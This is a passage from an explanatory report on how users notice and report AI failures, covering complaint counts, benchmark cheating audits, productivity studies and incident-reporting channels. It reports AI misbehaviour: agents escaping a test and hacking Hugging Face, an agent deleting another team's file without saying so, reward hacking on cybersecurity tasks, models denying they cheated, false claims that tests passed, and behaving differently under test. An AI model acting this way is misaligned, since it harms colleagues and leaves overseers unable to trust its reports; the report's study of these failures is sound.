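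The logs offer only limited support for the theory that agents forget. The researchers attributed 4.30% of the episodes to lost context and 36.49% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. However, a chat log doesn't show exactly what text reached the model, so lost context may have caused some of the failures in the second group. Causes were also hard to judge. The language model agreed with the experts on 72% of them, and in 26.85% of the episodes the log didn't show a cause.

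Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of failures per user message fell, but violated constraints and false reports made up a growing share of failures. The share of violated constraints clearly grew in both code editors and command-line tools. The growth in the share of false reports was not statistically significant in either group alone. False reports were more common in command-line sessions, which made up more of the later data, so part of the overall growth in their share may reflect a change in the tools people used.

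Tang and colleagues could see only what developers wrote. A developer annoyed by a broken rule will probably say so, but one who spots a small bug may just fix it in the editor, leaving no message for the researchers to find. A false report that nobody caught leaves no message either, so the 22.58% includes only false reports that developers noticed.

### Harms without a faulty output

In 90.50% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the failure made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but didn't damage the project. A benchmark that scores only the finished code wouldn't measure these effects, because an agent could pass every test even after needing five corrections and exhausting the developer's patience.

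Some complaints on Reddit don't involve a wrong answer. After an update changed a chatbot's personality, one user compared the experience to "watching a friend being slowly lobotomized", though the update may have worked as the company intended. Other users could not predict what the product would cost them, or had written to the company and received no reply. NIST's broad characteristics can cover these complaints, and the Reddit researchers classified the user's grief under safety. A taxonomy based on traces of an agent's actions can't cover them, because the traces would look normal.

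### What one user cannot see

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to screen job applications, and it recommends interviews for 50% of the qualified men and 45% of the equally qualified women. A woman it turns down sees only her own rejection, and half of the qualified men were rejected too. By the same calculation as for a decline in a model, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,560 applicants in each group. A researcher could detect it with fewer by submitting each application twice and changing only the name.

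Heavy users can miss bias because experience teaches them how a system treats them, but very little about how it treats anyone else. More hours with the chatbot would therefore not help the rejected applicant detect it. Taxonomies that sort failures one case at a time can also miss bias, because each rejection could seem reasonable to a coder who reads it alone, and the pattern would appear only in a comparison of hundreds.

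Users can spot confident errors, but only if they check. One Reddit user was trying to fix a website when ChatGPT suggested switching off a browser protection across the whole site, without mentioning that this would create a serious security flaw. The user knew enough to object, but a less experienced person would have had a working website and no reason to complain. If an attacker later stole data from the site, the owner might never connect the theft with the advice.

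A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. If it is more careful in tests, researchers will underestimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Users can't detect the difference either, because they have no test results to compare with their own experience. One small open model made fewer confident errors when its prompt rewarded doubt, but this is only weak evidence that a model can recognise a disguised test and act on it.

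Tests can also provoke behaviour that users would rarely encounter. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Because the agents weren't acting on a customer's request, no customer could have been the first to report the incident.

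### Cheating that looks like success

Reward hacking is especially hard for users to notice because it is, in effect, a way to make unfinished work pass a check. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The person who gave the instruction would see the extra space, while the other team would find a file missing and have no obvious reason to suspect an AI agent.

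The example comes from tests by the security startup Gray Swan, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

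OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two people using different agents for the same work could therefore form opposite theories about whether agents cheat, and both could be right about their own agent.

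A very low average can hide a weakness. A model would score 0.8%, as Astra did, if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A user whose daily work resembled that scenario would have a much worse agent than the ranking suggests. The 25 scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do, so the averages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular user will be cheated. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of models' training data, but this also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

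Most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own evaluations, often published in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These evaluations can miss cheating too. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model passed nearly 100% of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but included no audit for cheating. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model solved the tasks or found the solutions online.

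Earlier audits had found little cheating. NIST detected it in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

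The three audits didn't cover the same models under the same conditions, and NIST's percentage is a share of all logs rather than of successes, so the whole difference can't be attributed to closer reading. But a hundredfold range is a good reason to ask how an auditor looked for cheating before relying on the result.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and language models acting as judges can also be wrong. It therefore builds shortcuts into ordinary programming tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one. This avoids arguments about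 what the agent was trying to do, though it presumably works best for the shortcuts that someone thought to plant.

Users do report some cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents from GitHub, Hacker News and the discussion site LessWrong. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified that the incidents happened. Users will find the unwanted changes an overeager agent makes, but when an agent successfully alters a test, they see a message that everything passed. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with Gray Swan's rates, which are shares of runs.

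### From reports to rates

The number of reports about a failure depends on at least four things:

expected reports = *N* × *f* × *v* × *r*

*N* is the number of sessions, *f* is the share of sessions in which the failure occurs, *v* is the chance that the user notices it, and *r* is the chance that someone who notices it reports it.

Suppose that in 10,000 sessions, an agent crashes in 100 and gives a plausible but wrong answer in 500. Suppose also that users notice 90% of the crashes but only 1% of the wrong answers, which could happen if they checked one answer in 50 and recognised half of the errors they checked. They would notice 90 crashes and five wrong answers. If they are equally likely to report either failure once they notice it, crashes will produce 18 times as many reports, even though wrong answers are five times as common.

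A company that ranked problems by the number of complaints would put the crash far ahead. It couldn't correct the ranking from the complaints alone, because very different failure rates can produce the same count. If every user who notices a failure reports it, five reports from 10,000 sessions could mean that the failure occurs in 5% of sessions and users notice 1% of the cases, or that it occurs in 0.05% and they notice them all. In practice, *r* is also unknown and probably varies. People may be more willing to report an agent that deleted their files than one that misunderstood a question, and they may not report an error that embarrassed them at work.

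Complaints about a failure can increase even as it becomes rarer. Suppose wrong answers fall from 5% of sessions to 3%, but users now notice 4% of them instead of 1%. In every 10,000 sessions, the number they notice rises from 5 to 12. A folk theory could cause users to notice more. Once "it says it's done when it isn't" has spread through a forum, more people will run the code before accepting it, and they will catch false reports they would previously have believed. Tang and colleagues found that the share of false reports grew, and some of that growth could have come from developers who had learned to check.

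To estimate how common a failure is, an auditor has to examine a random sample of sessions, including those that left the user satisfied, and recognise the failure without relying on the user's reaction. The audit would still miss failures that its method can't detect, such as bias if the auditor judged each session separately.

Counting papers is no better, because a failure attracts research if researchers can reproduce it, measure it and say something new about it, regardless of how many people it affects. Thousands of broken connections to outside services may not lead to any papers, while one good paper may be enough to establish that models plan badly. Li and colleagues found 65 records of wrongly formatted input on GitHub and none in the research literature. Researchers presumably make that mistake too, but they can correct the format, rerun the experiment and leave the mistake out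 of the paper.

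## Does heavy use make people's theories more accurate?

Heavy users of an AI system see more failures they can learn from, but practice does not always improve judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, explains when it does.

### When experience teaches

Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell when a house was likely to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and had felt sure of judgements that turned out to predict almost nothing. They expected to disagree about intuition, but agreed that it is reliable under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that the same cues usually go with the same outcomes, and people need prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The regularity can be statistical, so poker players can learn which bets are favourable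 even though they will lose some of them.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without hand-washing between patients, and so spread the disease that confirmed the predictions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that give such misleading feedback "wicked".

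Code that won't run meets both conditions, because the programmer sees an error message within seconds and the same mistake usually produces the same message. A subtly wrong summary, by contrast, reads as well as an accurate one, and the user may discover the error weeks later or never. Someone who has read 1,000 summaries without checking any has had no practice at spotting the bad ones. The table applies the two conditions to these and other judgements.

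| What the user judges | Is there a stable pattern? | Is the feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether code runs | Yes | Yes, an error message appears within seconds |
| Whether an AI wrote a text | Yes, until the models change | Yes, for text the user asked an AI to write |
| Whether a summary is accurate | Partly | Only if someone compares it with the original |
| Whether threats improve answers | Hardly any | Misleading, because a second attempt often succeeds anyway |
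| Whether AI saves time | It varies with the task and the tool | No, because people rarely do the same task both ways |
| Why an answer was wrong | Several causes produce the same symptom | Rarely, because one remedy can work for several causes |

### Recognising AI text

The best evidence that heavy use teaches something comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of the 300 articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and the other half were AI-written counterparts with the same titles and subtitles.

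The four people who didn't use language models for writing did little better than chance. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch of 60, but also flagged about half of the human ones. The five who often used the models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 3%. These five then judged the other 240 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300. They succeeded even when a model had been given a list of the clues they looked for and told to avoid them.

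The frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. The others also thought that people write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. The researchers never told anyone which answers were right, so the frequent users must have already had this skill. They probably learned it through ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot for drafts see many examples of writing they know is AI-generated.

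The sample was only five people, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. Frequent users who edit or write for a living may also have been better readers to begin with. Recognising AI text is easier than explaining it, since a reader can learn that models overuse "testament" without knowing why.

### Knowing the task

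Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is much larger, but it measures knowledge of the task rather than experience with AI. A classifier used each transcript to rate the user's expertise, assess whether the session had succeeded, and check for hard evidence such as passing tests. Novices reached "verified success", meaning success backed by such evidence, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above.

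In sessions that ran into trouble, the gap was also large: experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Professional programmers had only a modest advantage. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

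Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, so experts' choice of easier tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may look like a novice because the session is going badly. A user's explicit approval also counted as evidence of success, and experts may be quicker to give it.

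If the effect is real, Kahneman and Klein's second condition helps explain it. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but notices that a script mishandles one month-end case. The accountant gets clear feedback from output that would look fine to most programmers. Someone who can't tell a correct account from an incorrect one would not get that feedback, even after using an agent for twenty hours a week.

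### Judging time saved

In early 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR tested whether programmers could tell how much AI was helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

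The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had shortened them by 20%. It had lengthened them by 19%. Outside experts made even less accurate predictions, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The same developers were good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Programmers get feedback on how long a task takes every time they finish one, but they rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they can't see how much time the tool has saved or lost them. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Some said using AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster.

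Most of these developers had only moderate experience with AI, typically tens to hundreds of hours, and fewer than half had used Cursor, the main tool in the trial. Those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The projects were large and old, and the developers knew them very well, so the result is weak evidence about new or unfamiliar code.

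METR's first experiment also provides little evidence about newer tools. In February, METR (2026) published early results from a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The estimate for the returning developers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, although the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls it "essentially unchanged".

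METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were unwilling to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The developers' belief in a 20% saving may therefore have become roughly true, but because the tools improved, not because anyone had learned from the mistake.

Developers may be better at predicting where AI will help than how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The difference is modest, and developers' holding back some tasks affects it too.

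Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but they estimated that they produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. They may have learned to use it better, people who benefit more may use it more, or heavy users may overestimate their gains more. The survey can't separate these explanations, but METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

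METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, reading about one experiment corrected their estimates more than months of use had corrected other people's. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well.

Some of the problems AI causes fall on other people, so even an attentive user may miss them. A programmer sees the finished code right away but may not know about a bug that a colleague finds a month later. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual output had risen, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster.

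### Confidence and AI literacy

Knowing more about AI does not necessarily help people judge their own work with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. They averaged about 13 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. In an earlier study, people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems, so ChatGPT probably did help, though less than the participants believed. A second study with 452 people, which paid extra for accurate self-assessment, found a similar pattern.

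Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The questionnaire relied on people's own reports of their AI literacy, so a generally confident person would score high on both literacy and overestimation. The part about practical use, which is closest to heavy use, had almost no correlation with overestimation (0.05). The study therefore gives no good reason to think that experience makes people better or worse at judging themselves.

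Most participants sent ChatGPT only one prompt per problem, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The researchers suggest that this gave participants few cues about whether the answer was right. A longer exchange might expose a contradiction, for example.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. They slightly underestimated their scores whether or not they had used AI, with no significant differences between the groups. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they managed their chatbot use or how well they did on the final task. Asking people whether they are experienced with AI may therefore reveal little about what they can do with it.

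Users may also base their impressions of a model on the wrong evidence. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers described the same models to some users as state of the art and to others as entry-level. How much users changed their minds afterwards depended on whether the model had met their expectations and whether they felt more confident, but not on how well they had done the task.

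### Why the skills come apart

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Heavy users of AI seem to have similarly mixed ability. They are often good at recognising patterns in output, because they see so many examples, but worse at judging causes, rates and their own performance, because using the system rarely reveals their mistakes.

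Experienced participants in Rapp and colleagues' study interpreted nonsense as an error, while novices saw something uncanny, but people can recognise an error without knowing its cause. The Arena voters who judged more harshly as they gained experience may have noticed more mistakes or just expected more.

Skilled people can also be right without knowing why. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found cues that the medical literature had not yet described. A heavy user may likewise correctly sense that an answer is wrong but explain it poorly, for example by saying "it's being lazy".

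Long-term users don't always experiment much. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied the opening messages of about 140,000 chats by 7,955 people in 2023 and 2024. Regular users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. Those who wrote "please" in their first five chats used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The association remained when the researchers allowed for stable differences between users, such as some people being more polite.

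People settled on different habits for phrasing requests, and those habits did not become more alike with experience. If one way of asking worked much better and practice revealed it, they should have converged. Either people stopped trying alternatives too soon, or phrasing mattered too little for them to learn from it. The tests of politeness and threats make the second explanation plausible for tone.

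### When a theory expires

A correct theory can become wrong when the model changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, warns that companies retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release, and that a newer model may follow the same instruction more strictly or interpret a vague one differently. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) points out that when a reliable prompt stops working, teachers may not realise that the cause is the model rather than something they did.

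This limits what a user has time to learn. Suppose someone does 20 tasks every working day for six months, uses one prompting habit for half of them and another for the rest, and succeeds 70% of the time with the first. By the same calculation as for a decline in a model, the smallest difference they could reliably detect in that time is about five percentage points.

In a study by Russell and colleagues, one frequent user's theory stopped working when the model changed. This person, one of five frequent users, caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only five of the 30 written by OpenAI's o1-Pro. They treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-Pro used them too. When the researchers told o1-Pro to disguise its style, the same person caught none. Another frequent user, who relied on a list of overused words and had never used Claude,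 missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch. The other three had no such trouble with any model, and neither failure showed up in the group's majority vote.

A visible change can prompt people to revise their habits. Zhu and colleagues found that users began to vary their phrasing again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But those users had chosen to switch, and a silent update would not alert them that the model had changed.

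*Experience Rot* (2026) examined a similar problem in AI agents, whose experience researchers can control more easily than people's. The agents carried over experience from earlier tasks, some of it outdated because a tool had changed. All but one of the models failed more often with outdated experience than with valid experience. The exception, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back what it had written after every change and corrected its errors. A change to who receives a mail service's replies by default harmed none of the models, because the agents always specified the recipients.

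## How are users' failure reports collected now?

The programmer whose assistant switched date formats could report the failure in several ways, but no existing channel reliably keeps all four pieces of information a researcher would need. A complete report would contain the symptom, the programmer's theory that the assistant "forgot", and enough context for someone else to reproduce the failure. To work out how common the failure is, a researcher would also need a denominator, the total number of sessions in which it could have happened.

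### Ratings and public posts

The quickest way for users to report a failure is to click the thumbs-down button below a reply. The company can usually look up the conversation, and it knows how many replies its model wrote. But a click marks only one reply, so if that reply contradicts something agreed an hour earlier, the click doesn't show where the agreement was made. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) add in *MonitrLLM* that these buttons record satisfaction in the moment, but not what the person was trying to do, whether they could use the answer or how much effort it took. Some products also have a comment box, where a user could write "it forgot". Ratings can also reinforce a failure, as OpenAI found when users' clicks helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

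Programmers can write anything on a forum or a public issue tracker, so these posts are a much richer source of theories. Ben Vanik's GitHub analysis of Claude Code contained a detailed theory about shortened reasoning, and Anthropic said that users' reports and reproducible examples helped it find the faults. However, many posts lack a transcript, and forums don't show how many sessions went well.

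Researchers who study these posts often discard users' theories about why the AI failed. In the Reddit study that used NIST's characteristics, "it forgot" and "they cut the context window to save money" could both have counted as complaints about reliability, although the first user blames the model and the second blames the company.

### Automated analysis of conversations

Companies have the conversations themselves, so they don't have to wait for users to report failures. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations with Claude without people reading them.

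*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how the system works. A language model extracts a feature from each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups chats with similar features and summarises each group. It then removes groups with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats. Finally, a model grades each remaining summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means the summary contains direct identifiers such as names.

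This method covers people who never complain, and the company knows how many chats it analysed. But a summary of requests would show that people ask for help with date formats, not whether the answers were wrong. To find failures, the company would have to extract something else, such as users' objections, and it would still miss objections posted only on forums.

The privacy filter also hides rare failures. If 40 people in a million conversations described the same failure, a 50-conversation minimum would remove their group from the results. New failures are especially likely to be lost this way, since few people have seen them yet.

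In a later analysis, Anthropic directly judged whether Claude Code sessions succeeded, which gives a failure rate. But a failed session could look successful if the user was fooled into approving the work.

### Incident databases and flaw reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have done so. The public AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but most of its entries are based on news articles. A failure therefore usually has to interest a journalist before it is included, so a minor one, such as a wrong date format, is unlikely to appear. The articles also probably describe what happened in more detail than the prompts that led to it.

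*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also lists seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make:

- its policy goal
- who submits and receives reports
- which types of incident it covers
- whether harm must have occurred or a risk is enough
- whether anyone enforces reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

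None of the seven concerns what the reporter thinks caused the incident.

Flaw disclosure comes from software security, where researchers who find a vulnerability can usually follow an established procedure to report it to the company. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaw disclosure in AI lags far behind. They propose standardised flaw reports and rules of engagement for outside researchers. A workshop version, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, describes report forms that companies can triage quickly, rewards for people who find flaws, and coordination centres for flaws that affect several developers' models.

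A developer needs to reproduce a flaw before fixing it, so a good flaw report should preserve the context better than most forum posts do. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes reporting mainly for people who test systems deliberately, and describes the beneficiaries as independent, third-party researchers. A heavy user whose chats get worse after an hour may have noticed a real problem but have no single prompt that demonstrates it.

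Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it excludes ordinary complaints.

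### Reporting to the authorities

Members of the public can report AI incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) under a state law, SB 53. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the office's portal for confidential reports. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. Because those reasons are a legal argument, someone could complete the report without saying what they think caused the failure.

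Few users will ever see an incident that qualifies. The law covers four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

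A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The rule on deception doesn't cover a coding agent that falsely tells a customer that its tests passed, because the customer is not the developer.

According to the state, even the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,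 2026) recommended wider incident reporting, but this is still a proposal.

A report from the public may also go unread. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so unread reports won't be counted there. Researchers can't get the reports through public-records requests, because the law exempts them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists several choices California has to make, including how to triage information about incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

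Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact it. This requirement may matter more to ordinary users than the law's better-known provisions, but the law doesn't specify what the developer should do with the messages.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73) and lets anyone complain to those authorities about a suspected breach of the Act (Article 85). To complain about a failure, a user therefore has to identify a possible breach. Bias in a chatbot that screens job applications might qualify, but a date in the wrong format wouldn't.

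That route is of limited use for now. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of changes that mainly gained time, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026). Most duties for high-risk systems of this kind now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), so until then a complaint that a company has broken one of them has little legal basis. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

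### Users who audit together

Job applicants who compare results might be able to tell whether a chatbot is biased, which none of them could learn from a single rejection. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of investigation. In an everyday audit, people notice troubling behaviour while using a system normally, then try to understand it and test it further. Shen and colleagues argue that users can find problems that centrally organised audits miss, regardless of how much they know about the algorithm.

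In September 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. They posted tall images with a white politician at one end and a Black politician at the other, and checked which face the preview kept. When people suggested that the order of the faces or the colour of a tie might explain the result, users changed these and tried again. Twitter later ran tests, found a small average preference for white faces, and stopped cropping most photos automatically.

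In a user-driven audit, users' theories determine what they test next. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examined posts from four cases and found that some users contributed hypotheses and evidence, while others supplied context or spread the findings. Participants may have no explicit or even consistent goal. Companies can also organise audits by asking employees or a hired crowd to test a system.

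*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos et al., 2022) used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. Participants' experience of social bias strongly influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted what they found, and discussion with others helped them make sense of it. A group is therefore likely to overlook harms that none of its members has experienced.

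*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites search engines, rating systems and machine translation as areas where users found problems that experts had missed. Because users turned out to be right in these cases, a fair assessment would also count suspicions that were not confirmed, just as it would count the forum theories that nobody quotes.

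Ojewale and colleagues describe a tool by Lam and colleagues (2022) that makes such audits less haphazard by guiding people without technical training through forming a hypothesis, collecting evidence and communicating the result. This kind of support may be even more useful for chatbots. Twitter cropped the same photo the same way for everyone, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently by chance, so a group needs to repeat each test many times.

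### Conversations with the user's verdict

MonitrLLM is a browser extension that collects ChatGPT conversations and users' judgements of how they went. The user fills in a short form describing the conversation, its purpose and how it turned out, then adds a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 and a link to the conversation. The software uses the link to retrieve the full transcript.

Ojewale and colleagues tested it for two weeks with 26 students at one American university. They asked the students to use ChatGPT as usual and report conversations worth reflecting on, good or bad, ideally at least one a day. The students submitted 206 reports, about eight each. Excluding reports whose links no longer worked left 194 conversations from 25 students.

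Two researchers coded every conversation, reading the student's notes before the transcript. They counted a failure only if the notes or the rating showed that the student hadn't achieved their goal. By this standard, 45 conversations (23%) failed, even though the average rating was 4.19 out of 5.

| Task | Conversations | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 6 | 33.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 25 | 32.0% |
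| Information and explanation | 78 | 26.9% |
| Writing and editing | 26 | 26.9% |
| Brainstorming | 13 | 15.4% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 11.8% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 11.5% |

The differences between tasks are uncertain because the groups are small. For example, eight failures in 25 coding conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 52%. The mathematics figure also contains an error, since two failures in 16 would be 12.5%.

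Conversations in which the student sent at least one follow-up failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt. Students also kept writing because the first answer had failed, and the researchers treat a long exchange as a sign of difficulty, so the difference does not by itself confirm the theory that long chats make a model worse. The experiments on long conversations are better evidence for that theory because they controlled what the model received.

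In their notes, students described failures that their ratings alone would not have shown. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but wrote that the answers were inaccurate "about 10% of the time". On average, students rated conversations with factual errors 3.57 and those in which the model misunderstood the request 2.80. The researchers suggest that some students noticed only part of the error. A company that looked only at the lowest ratings would therefore find misunderstandings more easily than factual errors.

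Ojewale and colleagues warn that a student who accepts an unverifiable answer won't write a note about it, so the failure goes unrecorded. They therefore treat the seven factual errors they found as a minimum. The 23% is also a rate among conversations students chose to report, not among all their conversations. The researchers suggest adding an option to capture a random sample automatically, though this alone wouldn't reveal errors the students missed.

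The form has no question about why a conversation failed, but some students explained anyway. One called a brainstorming answer "really generic" and thought this was inevitable because the model didn't know much about them. The obvious remedy under this folk theory is to tell the model more. The researchers still filed the case under "dissatisfaction unspecified", their category for failures whose cause they couldn't identify.

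### What each channel keeps

| Channel | Symptom | User's theory | Context to reproduce the failure | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | Only that the user disliked a reply | Only in an optional comment | Partly, if the company looks up the chat | Yes, for the company |
| Forums and issue trackers | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Clio | Only if the analysis looks for it | Usually lost in the summary | Not in the summaries | Yes |
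| Incident databases | Yes | Only if the source mentions it | Seldom | No |
| Flaw reports | Yes | If the reporter adds it | Yes, in a good report | No |
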